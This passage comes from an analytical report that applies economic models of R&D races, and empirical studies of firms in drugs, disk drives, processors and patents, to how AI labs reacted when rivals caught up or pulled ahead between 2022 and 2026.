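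Companies seem to have reacted to their rivals' announcements. Two drugs with the same flaw could instead have failed independently at about the same time, which is a version of the common-opportunity problem. If that explained the results, companies should also have ended more projects shortly before the announcements, but Krieger found no significant increase in the three quarters beforehand. For drugs with the same technology and disease, the increase came entirely in the six months afterwards. He found similar results when he repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have failed on their own. The reaction fits the models of Choi and of Malueg and Tsutsui, in which firms learn from their rivals how hard a problem is.

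Competition still mattered in less crowded markets, where companies were significantly less likely to give up on a drug after a rival with a different technology failed. Companies reacted less to any kind of news when their own drug was in the final stage of trials, which makes sense if they already had good evidence about it.

Krieger looked only at failures. Rivals might draw the opposite lesson from a success, and Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*. They linked drug candidates to similar molecules that companies developed later, and found that novel candidates led to more successful drugs than incremental ones did. Similar molecules are weaker evidence of a reaction than the timing of the failures Krieger studied, because later developers may have been following the same science as the first.

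### Who brings out the next disk drive?

Drug companies can learn from each other and still take little notice of who is ahead, but makers of hard disk drives seem to have behaved differently. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, chose the disk drive industry because racing should be easier to detect there. He found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance, and entry and exit.

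Lerner's result contradicts epsilon-preemption. He considers it in line with Reinganum's work, where the replacement effect holds the leader back.

There is a simpler explanation, though. Suppose two firms ignore each other and each release a better drive every two years, one in odd years and the other in even years. Each new drive puts its maker ahead, so the next improvement always comes from the follower. Controlling for technological opportunity would not remove this pattern. But Lerner also found weaker effects where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Reactions to particular rivals should matter less in those cases, while a simple product cycle would produce the same effect as elsewhere.

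Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why established disk-drive makers brought out new products later than entrants did. He used data from 1981 to 1998 to estimate a model of the industry in which firms decide when to innovate. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate before their rivals and could do so at a much lower cost than entrants. They still delayed, because a new drive would take sales from their old ones. This replacement effect explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and entrants.

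Igami's figure for the strength of each motive depends on the model's assumptions about how firms behave, so it can't test those assumptions. It is also about established firms and newcomers, and an established firm isn't always the technological leader. Still, both disk-drive studies suggest that a firm with a good product on sale can be slow to replace it even when rivals are close. Economists also cite Khanna's *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (1995) as evidence that firms that fall behind try to catch up.

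### Did AMD make Intel innovate faster?

Between 1993 and 2004, Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated what Intel would have done without AMD. They had 48 quarters of data on prices, market shares, production costs and research spending. They measured innovation directly, by how fast each processor ran on standard tests, rather than by patents.

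In Goettler and Gordon's model, both firms choose their prices and research spending, and buyers decide when to upgrade. They found the settings that made the model best match real averages, such as typical prices and rates of innovation. They then removed AMD and solved the model again.

Without AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2% faster. Performance doubled about every seven quarters, and the faster rate would have shortened that only slightly, to about 6.7. Buyers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because prices would have risen by 50%.

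In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel would have innovated faster without AMD because processors last for years. A monopolist still competes with the chips it has already sold, so it has to improve on them to sell new ones. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Without AMD, Intel would also have earned more from each upgrade. If enough buyers had been first-time customers, competition from AMD would have made Intel innovate faster. The result also reversed when Goettler and Gordon ignored how long buyers keep their processors.

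In the model, innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, so a weaker AMD could have been better for innovation than either no AMD or AMD as it was. AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out by rewarding computer makers for using only Intel's chips, and Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the dispute.

The result also depends on how much a follower can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed many of their technologies to each other, which helped keep the gap small. When Goettler and Gordon removed this help from their model, the follower fell too far behind and gave up. Two firms there innovated faster than a monopolist when followers got moderate help, but not when they got none or a lot. Aghion and colleagues found a similar pattern for imitation.

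Intel and AMD each spent a fairly constant share of revenue on research, even as the gap between them changed. Intel's lead widened when it released the Pentium, narrowed when AMD released the K6 in 1997, and disappeared in mid-2000 as sales of AMD's Athlon grew. Intel may still have moved engineers to more urgent projects or brought releases forward.

### What do firms do after losing a patent race?

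In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patents for the telephone on the same day. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found many modern cases like theirs. American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so a firm can apply without knowing that a rival has already claimed the same invention. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million examination documents for such rejections and looked for pairs of applications filed within 18 months of each other.

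By this definition, 10% to 11% of patents were part of a race. The share was almost 16% in computing and about 5% in biotechnology. These figures measure how often firms work on the same thing at the same time, which could happen just because they saw the same opportunity. Thompson and Kuhn accept that some of the firms probably didn't know they had a rival.

Their evidence about what happens afterwards is more useful. When two firms file within six months of each other, the order is close to chance, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike. Winners were 11% more likely than losers to build on their invention and produced 14% more follow-on work, as measured by later patents that cited their own earlier ones. Losers' later patents were less similar to the disputed invention, which suggests the losers were looking for ways around it.

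Most losers carried on, and about 67% received a patent, though usually a narrower one. About 33% abandoned their application, compared with about 12% of winners. MIT Sloan (2020) described this difference as almost threefold when it announced the published study. The method can't detect a follower that quits before filing, so these figures don't show how many firms drop out when they fall behind. The estimates of follow-on work also leave out losers that abandoned their application, so they probably understate the effect of winning.

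Winning or losing a race made no measurable difference to a firm's total research spending or profit. Large firms are in so many races that their wins and losses nearly cancel out. A firm in 100 even races should win about 50, give or take 5, so one more loss hardly changes its overall results. In most race models, each firm has a single project and a win or loss has a large effect, but that effect would rarely be visible in company accounts.

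*Beyond the finish line* (Hong, 2024) also used pairs of simultaneous patent applications, but found that losing a patent race made leading technology firms innovate more than winning one did. The effect was larger in firms with more short-term investors and in firms whose chief executives had less protection from shareholder pressure. Hong's explanation is that managers who have lost a race worry about their position and try to make up for the loss.

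The two results could both be right if losers do less work on the disputed invention and more on other things. Thompson and Kuhn's finding that total research spending doesn't change is harder to reconcile with Hong's result, though managers under pressure might get more patents out of the same budget, perhaps by filing for ideas they would otherwise not have patented. Either way, Hong's evidence points to a motive missing from the race models, in which firms care only about profit.

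A rival's hit product is a bigger setback than a lost patent. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* that when demand for a new product is unexpectedly high, rivals often have to change their strategy, and more of them than usual leave the industry. The common-opportunity problem applies here too, because unexpected demand shows every firm what customers want. A firm that changes course may therefore be responding more to customers than to the rival.

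### How far do the results carry to firms that spend much more?

Contrary to the starkest predictions, rivals in these studies don't match each other's spending dollar for dollar, and followers often continue after a setback. The studies agree less about whether leaders or followers work harder. Followers innovated more than leaders in disk drives, but firms that had just won a patent did more follow-on work than those that had lost. This may be because a patent protects further work on the same invention, while a successful disk drive gives its maker sales that the next model would displace.

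Most of these firms also had many projects. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals' failures saved 1,683 quarters of phase II trials and redirected more than $2 billion, or roughly $1.2 million per project per quarter. A large drug company can stop such a project and give its researchers other work. A firm that has put most of its money into one technology can't spread its losses this way, so a rival's breakthrough should have a much larger effect on its total spending. The steady budgets at drug companies and Intel are therefore weak evidence that such a firm would keep its budget steady.

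It is less clear whether the firm would continue or quit. As in Fudenberg and colleagues' race, the money it has already spent gives it a reason to continue. But if each further year costs billions, even a modest fall in its chance of winning may make continuing unprofitable. None of these studies covers firms for which past spending and the cost of continuing are both so large.

Bigger budgets also make firms more dependent on investors. *Cash breeds Success* examined American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 and found that a firm was more likely to win a patent race if it had more cash and its rivals had less. Firms with more cash may also have had better researchers, so money may not explain all of the difference. But a firm that can't pay for the next stage itself depends on how investors interpret a rival's breakthrough, which they may see as proof that the technology works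 or as a sign that they have backed the wrong firm.

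## What do the models predict for AI labs when the gap changes?

The race models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions, so any prediction for AI labs depends on which assumptions fit the industry.

### Is there one prize or a growing market?

AI labs sell products while they race, and their market is growing quickly. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was rising three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

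In a growing market, a lab can lose market share and still increase its revenue. If its share falls from a half to a quarter while the market quadruples, its revenue doubles. Stage-race models, in which the loser gets nothing, therefore describe the present badly, though they may still describe the end of the race. In Gan's model, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership but does not guarantee it.

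Growth can also change how a leader responds to being caught. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's yearly profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Suppose a step forward raises a lab's profit by 50% and cuts its rival's by a sixth. If two level labs earn 100 each and one moves a step ahead, the leader earns 150 and the other earns 83. Once the other catches up, each earns 125.

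The leader's gain in profit from another step falls from 75 to 62.5 when the follower catches up, while the follower's gain rises from about 42 to 62.5. So the lab that catches up has more reason to invest than before, as in the step-by-step model, but the former leader has slightly less. This is because each step multiplies a lab's profit, and the same percentage gain is worth more to a lab that earns more. The calculation counts only the next step's effect on yearly profit, so a leader worried about losing its position for good might still speed up.

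### How far apart are the labs?

On 30 September 2026, Google released a model that matched OpenAI's on a widely used measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, and its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 41, and its previous model above the Flash class had scored 30. Google had not released a proprietary model in that larger class for more than seven months.

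A lab can match a rival in capability and still be a step behind in what it can profitably sell. The labs' models differed much more in cost than in capability. Gemini 4 Argon cost $1.99 per test task at a temporary half-price discount, and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well for about $0.74.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let trailing labs put pressure on the leaders. In July, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding on Arena, a platform for evaluating AI. That ranking covers only one skill, so it doesn't show that the overall gap had closed.

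The leading labs therefore look more like firms that are level or one step apart than like the distant followers that give up in the race models. But a single release can open a gap as suddenly as Google's release closed one.

### How fast does copying work?

A follower can learn from a rival's published methods, build on open weights, or train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. It is hard to tell how much each route contributes, because a follower that catches up may have done the work itself. The scores of Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3 do not show that copying closed the gap.

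Anthropic thinks that knowledge of its methods could help its rivals. When the AI evaluation group METR examined research at the company, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

The speed of copying affects the size of the response more than its direction. In the step-by-step example, a follower that catches up more than doubles its effort whether copying takes two and a half years on average or six months. But everyone invests much less when copying is faster.

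Larger profits can offset the effect of faster copying on research. If copying is five times as fast and a leader's profit is 25 times as high, the formulas give the original pattern with every rate multiplied by five. So quick copying in AI is not by itself a reason to expect little research, as long as even a short lead is valuable enough.

### Can labs see each other's unreleased models?

Labs see each other's products, but not the stronger models each lab keeps for its own use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when these internal models are counted. Mowshowitz reports that including newer internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

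A rival's release therefore shows what the rival could do weeks or months earlier, and suggests that something better may already exist. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that a longer delay before capabilities become visible lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In Fudenberg and colleagues' 1983 model, such a delay can also keep a follower in the race.

Secrecy also complicates the idea of a sudden shock. A lab that has an equally good model ready may react to a rival's launch by releasing it, without changing its research. To outsiders, the release looks like a burst of innovation.

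### Does a lead feed on itself?

A leader might use its best model to build the next one faster, and the evidence for this is strongest at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

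Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other labs' models.

METR tentatively attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

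By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, its AI lab, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

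A lab can automate a lot of coding without speeding up much. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes only 1.25 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more optimistic. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he calculates from this that each researcher's output more than doubled. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

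Google's account has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The interview doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could contribute a lot to progress without making it much faster than before. Google may also have set a stricter test for "significant" than METR did.

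Companies' own assessments deserve some caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. If the difference between the two labs is real, though, it is what we would expect to see early in a self-reinforcing lead.

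Even then, the gap in capability might grow while the gap in months stays the same. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the first half of the progress takes about 15 of them. If a second lab follows the same path three months behind, it trails by about 4% of the total progress early on, but it is only halfway through when the leader finishes.

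The follower is still just three months behind. For that delay to grow as well, the leader must gain something the follower won't have when it reaches the same point, which could be more money. As Todd points out, more revenue pays for more computing power, so a lab that turns a lead in capability into a lead in sales can keep widening the gap.

### When a rival closes the gap

In the step-by-step example, with copying at 0.4 and the toughness of competition at 0.75, a follower that catches up raises its effort from 0.43 to 0.89, and the former leader raises its effort from 0 to 0.89. Their combined effort quadruples, and their research spending rises more than eightfold. The average wait for the next advance in the best technology falls from 1.77 years to 0.56.

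The leader's jump from zero effort is the least believable part of the prediction, because it depends on the model limiting the lead to one step. An AI lab that moves two steps ahead can probably charge more, win more customers and use its better AI in its own research. So a leading lab should already be working hard when a rival catches up, and its effort should rise much less than the economic model predicts.

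In these models, level firms innovate most when they earn little by sharing the market, so a price war would strengthen level labs' incentive to innovate. Google launched its model at half price just as it drew level with OpenAI. The discount may have been an ordinary launch promotion, but if level labs keep undercutting each other, each has more to gain by pulling ahead.

Most of these models have only two firms, so what happens to a third lab is less obvious. Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race extends easily to three. With the prize, interest rate and costs used earlier, a leader that is halfway runs at a hazard rate of 0.53, while two followers run at 0.25 each. When one follower also gets halfway, both front-runners speed up to 0.71. The remaining follower slows to 0.18, which halves its spending, because it now has two strong rivals and reaching halfway would only make it one of three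 firms at that point.

In Gilbert, Riis and Riis's extension of the step-by-step model, too, the more firms reach the frontier, the smaller each one's share of the profit. But a second lab's success may convince the third that the leader's method works at other labs, and Choi's model suggests that this could keep the third lab in the race.

### When a rival pulls ahead

When a gap opens, the step-by-step model's figures reverse, so the new leader stops and the other lab roughly halves its effort. In the three-lab version of the two-stage race, the labs left behind also slow, from 0.36 to 0.25, but the new leader speeds up from 0.36 to 0.53 because it is closer to a prize that ends the race. The leader in the step-by-step model stops because it already has all that its lead can bring.

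In Liu, Mian and Sufi's example with a 10% interest rate, the new leader hardly changes its effort, because one more step would give it a lead it can't lose. If AI research speeds itself up, labs may believe that such a lead is possible, and that belief alone would make a leader keep up its effort.

The table summarizes these predictions. The first two prediction columns apply when a follower catches up, the next two when one of two level labs moves ahead, and the last to a lab that stays behind in either case. For families whose original models have only two firms, the last column extends the models' reasoning.

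| Model family | Gap closes: former leader | Gap closes: lab that caught up | Gap opens: new leader | Gap opens: lab left behind | Third lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless races | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Preemption without luck | Competes until one lab gains an edge | Competes until one lab gains an edge | Coasts to the finish | Quits | Quits |
| Races in stages, with luck | Faster | Much faster | Faster in a two-stage race, slower in a tug-of-war | Slower, may quit | Slower, may quit |
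| Step-by-step innovation | Faster, from zero | Faster | Stops | Slower | Slower if the frontier gets more crowded |
| Races for a secure lead | Little change, or slower | Faster | Keeps going until safe | Slower, eventually quits | No clear prediction |
| Accumulated know-how | Faster | Eases off | Eases off | Often works harder than the leader | Slower if it knows little |
| Unknown difficulty | Little change | Little change | Little change | May speed up | May speed up |

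The models' predictions are most similar for the lab that catches up. It works harder in the races with stages, the step-by-step model and the races for a secure lead, and it gains more from its next step in the growing market described above. The exception is the know-how model, in which past research partly substitutes for current research. That assumption seems a poor fit for a lab that must train a new AI model for each advance, although its earlier findings certainly help.

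Most models also predict that a lab slows down when it falls behind. This is doubtful in AI, mainly because a rival's breakthrough shows that something is possible, often when nobody knew it was. A lagging lab can also earn money in a large, quickly growing market without ever taking the lead. An AI lab that falls a step behind is therefore more likely to keep going than the racing models suggest, though a lab that depends on winning one final prize is more likely to quit.

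### What would settle how a leader behaves?

The models disagree most about what the leader does. How a leader responds when a rival catches up won't settle the disagreement, because several families of models predict that the leader speeds up, and a burst of effort would fit nearly all of them. The useful cases for telling the models apart are those where the leader pulls further ahead.

The models differ in how much computing power the leader puts into capability research after its lead grows. Gan divides a lab's computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. If the leader's research computing falls, it is coasting, as in the step-by-step and know-how models. If the leader maintains or increases its research computing, it is acting as though a further step or a final prize still matters. If it maintains its research at first but cuts back once its rivals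 have fallen far behind, the races for a secure lead fit best.

The share of a lab's computing power that goes to research could be misleading on its own. A better model attracts customers, and serving them takes chips, so the share might fall even though the lab hasn't lost interest in going further. A better measure would be the total amount of computing power used for research, compared with what the lab had planned before its lead grew. Labs don't publish this figure, but METR's access to training compute data at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator could check it.

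Release dates are a much weaker test, because a leader with several unreleased models can release one a month while its research slows, and another leader can work at full speed on a model that won't appear for a year.

### What can change in weeks, and what takes years?

In the models, effort is a single number that firms can change immediately, but a lab can adjust its effort in several ways, some much faster than others.

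A lab can announce or release a finished model within days. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October. Rivals therefore had almost two weeks to plan a reply, and Artificial Analysis had published the model's scores before the general release. The News International counts four Gemini 4 launches between 13 October and 18 November. Research on all four must have begun well before any rival could have reacted to the first.

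Prices can change even faster. A lab can also release a nearly finished AI model sooner by shortening its testing, without improving the model. Hopenhayn and Squintani's economic model, in which firms choose only when to disclose an invention, describes this decision better than models of research effort do.

A lab can also move chips from serving customers to research within weeks. This is probably closest to what the models mean by effort, but the gain may be modest. In Gan's scenario, a lab that raises the research share of its computing power from 50% to 60% finishes in about 17 months instead of 18. If it instead took the whole 5% assigned to safety research, it would save about two weeks. The savings are small because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace at any given level of capability.

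Building more capacity has a larger effect but takes longer. Doubling a lab's chips throughout the same scenario would cut the 18 months to a little over 14. But a lab can't double its chips as soon as a rival releases a good model. It needs sites, power, buildings and equipment, and its suppliers have other customers waiting. If a new data centre took two years from decision to opening, it would open too late to help in an 18-month race that had already begun.

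Current investment therefore reflects what labs expected some time ago. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. A plan that large can hardly be a response to something a rival did in the autumn, but it could be a response to the race as a whole, since a company that expects rivals to catch up has reason to build before they do.

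Because data centres take a long time to build, it is also hard to tell whether a lab has given up. A discouraged follower may go on opening data centres it ordered when it was level with the leader, and use them to serve customers. A follower that has decided to sprint may look no bigger for a year or two. In the first weeks after a gap changes, the race models can therefore be tested only on how labs divide the chips they already have.

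## What have AI labs done when a rival caught up or pulled ahead?

When a rival caught up, leading AI labs usually reacted within weeks, mostly by moving staff and computing power between projects and by releasing models they had nearly finished. Rich companies that fell behind kept going and often tried harder, while several smaller ones stopped trying to build the best models.

A few selected episodes can show that events are consistent with a model, but they can't be used to estimate the size of an effect. The best-known episodes also tend to be those where labs reacted most visibly, and some apparent reactions are probably coincidences. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. A lab that released a model every six weeks and ignored its rivals would still release one within four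 weeks after about two-thirds of their launches.

### OpenAI and Meta after DeepSeek-R1

At the start of 2025, OpenAI led in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that solved problems about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost less. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that some technology and energy shares fell a week after the release.

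OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and promised much better models. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* quotes him saying that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" but mostly continue with its research plans. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that within two weeks of R1's release, he also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open-source models.

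About two months later, on the day it raised $40 billion, OpenAI announced that it would release an open model. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, attributed the decision only partly to DeepSeek. Around the end of the year, the newsletter Interconnects described another developer using OpenAI's open model to produce training data.

Meta, which was already behind OpenAI, assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to respond to DeepSeek, according to *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed R1 with investors on 29 January, he said that the company hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances and that it was too early to tell what they meant for spending (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

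On the same day, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had reaffirmed its plan to spend $60–65 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024. This increase of at least 50% was not a response to R1. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending*, Zuckerberg had announced the plan the week before, just after OpenAI and its partners unveiled a $500 billion data centre project. R1 had been out for only a few days by then, too short a time to plan that much construction. Meta also expected most of the money to go to its core business, so we can learn little from the total about its research on leading models.

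OpenAI's public response resembles Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which firms choose only when to disclose an invention. Altman said OpenAI would bring releases forward and keep its research plan. The stage-race models and the step-by-step model predict that a leader does more research when a rival catches up. Altman's statement is weak evidence against them, because he had good reason to seem unworried and any change in research would have taken months to show.

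Meta set out to copy what it could, which fits the role of imitation in the step-by-step model. But R1 also led people to revise their beliefs about how much computing power good models need. Investors seem to have concluded that labs would buy fewer chips. Zuckerberg argued that a lab could use the extra chips to run its models for longer on each question, and that Meta would need many anyway to serve billions of people. Choi's model, in which firms learn from a rival's success, allows for either conclusion, so it is consistent with the episode but doesn't predict what happened to spending.

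### OpenAI after Gemini 3

In late 2025, OpenAI was still well ahead in users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*). In November, Google released Gemini 3, which quickly won praise for its writing, coding and answers to business questions.

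On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI planned to continue the push for eight weeks. It had declared similar alerts over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that the company took R1 more seriously than Altman's calm reaction implied.

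Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. On the company's own test of professional tasks, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building GPT-5.2 for many months. Outside testers had been using it for several weeks, so Kahn (2025) inferred in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red.

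OpenAI was close to releasing a model that beat Gemini 3 on the company's own tests when Google seemed to overtake it. Outsiders could compare only released models, so they probably thought the gap had changed more than it had.

The code red itself is better evidence of a response. OpenAI postponed advertising, giving up revenue it was counting on, and Simo confirmed that more resources had gone to ChatGPT. The stage races and the step-by-step model predict this. But OpenAI moved effort between projects, and there is no sign that it spent more in total. Much of the extra work was also meant to improve a product, which doesn't necessarily advance the technology.

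Rivals may also have learned from Gemini 3 that labs could still make gains in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Many people in the industry had thought such gains were nearly exhausted, but Google credited pre-training with part of Gemini 3's improvement. OpenAI said it had improved pre-training in GPT-5.2 as well. If GPT-5.2 was already finished when Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI can't have learned this from Google, and the two labs probably reached the same conclusion separately, although they appeared to be copying each other. This is the common-opportunity problem that complicates studies of drug companies.

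The most consistent prediction across the economic models is that a lab speeds up after catching up, but Google's record provides little support for it. Fortune (2026) noted that by June 2026 Google's best AI models often ranked outside the top five, and asked whether the company was dropping out of the leading group. Google did not pull away, but its research may not have slowed, since its rivals could have moved faster.

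### American and Chinese labs after Kimi K3

In July 2026, the leading publicly available models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 16 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by the end of the month. K3 ranked first in front-end coding on Arena. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader comparison of text models, and was priced 40% lower. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

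Some observers doubted that K3 had changed much. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early tests might exaggerate how reliably K3 did real work. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought people were overreacting to K3, as they had to DeepSeek, but he expected it to threaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

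Moonshot also could not serve all the customers it attracted by coming close to the leaders in capability. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explained that the company stopped taking new subscribers within days because it did not have enough computing power. Releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own chips.

Alibaba, also a Chinese company, introduced the next strong competitor, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August. It did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several of Alibaba's tests. *Anthropic Says the House Is on Fire* (Wright, 2026) lists its prices as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. (A token is a word or part of one.) A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $3.20 on Alibaba's model and $20 on Anthropic's.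 Alibaba must have begun work on the model long before K3 appeared, so only the release timing and perhaps the price could have been a response to it.

The clearest American response was political. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". One observer quoted by Axios saw American lab leaders' lobbying against open weights as a sign that they were worried. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. The newsletter The Sequence noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed it.

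*The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported on 7 October that several Western companies had released open models in the past week. These releases are poor evidence of a reaction to K3. K3 may have hurried some of them, but twelve weeks is a short time to build a large model from scratch, and OpenAI had needed many months for GPT-5.2. American interest in open models had also revived around the end of 2025, and the Canadian company Cohere had an open model dated May 2026, which Interconnects included among its recent picks.

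It's hard to tell whether this episode fits the step-by-step model, because K3 would change two things. A cheap rival makes competition tougher, which gives level labs a stronger reason to pull ahead, but open weights make copying easier, which weakens that reason. Either more research or less would therefore fit the model. The model also leaves out lobbying, which a leader might use to protect its profits without innovating. In that respect the episode resembles AMD's dispute with Intel over access to the market.

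### Google after ChatGPT

The first big shock of the current AI race hit Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014 and had a dominant, very profitable search business to protect. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon used it for questions they might have asked a search engine.

Google declared its own code red in 2022, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search (Fortune, 2025). In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. By December, its new Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks. The public release in early 2024 went badly because the model produced absurd pictures of historical figures. Kahn and colleagues judge that Google's models became at least as capable as OpenAI's only during 2025.

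Models of races in which a follower slows down or quits fit this episode badly. Google reorganised its research and set out to catch up, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned full time. Google was clearly not giving up, though these changes don't show how much more it spent.

The model of an incumbent facing an entrant fits better, because in that model the incumbent works hard only once an entrant is likely enough to take its profits. ChatGPT would have raised Google's estimate of that risk from low to high almost overnight. Choi's model also fits, since ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could attract a huge audience. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same product both threatened Google and gave it new information.

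### Meta after Llama 4

At the beginning of 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's goal for Llama 4, its next family of open models, was to lead. He also expected AI to be able to do the work of a mid-level engineer that year, and thought the first company to build such AI would have a meaningful advantage in AI research. His reasoning is close to that in the races for a secure lead.

Meta's Llama 4 came out in April and disappointed, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. After what Interconnects later called the "Llama 4 fiasco", Meta released little for developers of open models and seemed to be changing its priorities.

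In January 2026, after Llama 4 had failed, Zuckerberg predicted a "major AI acceleration" and Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for the year, according to *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026). The upper figure is more than twice what Meta had planned for 2025 before the failure.

This is weak evidence against the prediction that a lab slows down when it falls behind. Meta's spending was already rising fast before it fell behind, and other technology companies, including Alphabet, also planned to spend heavily. The increase could therefore reflect shared optimism about AI.

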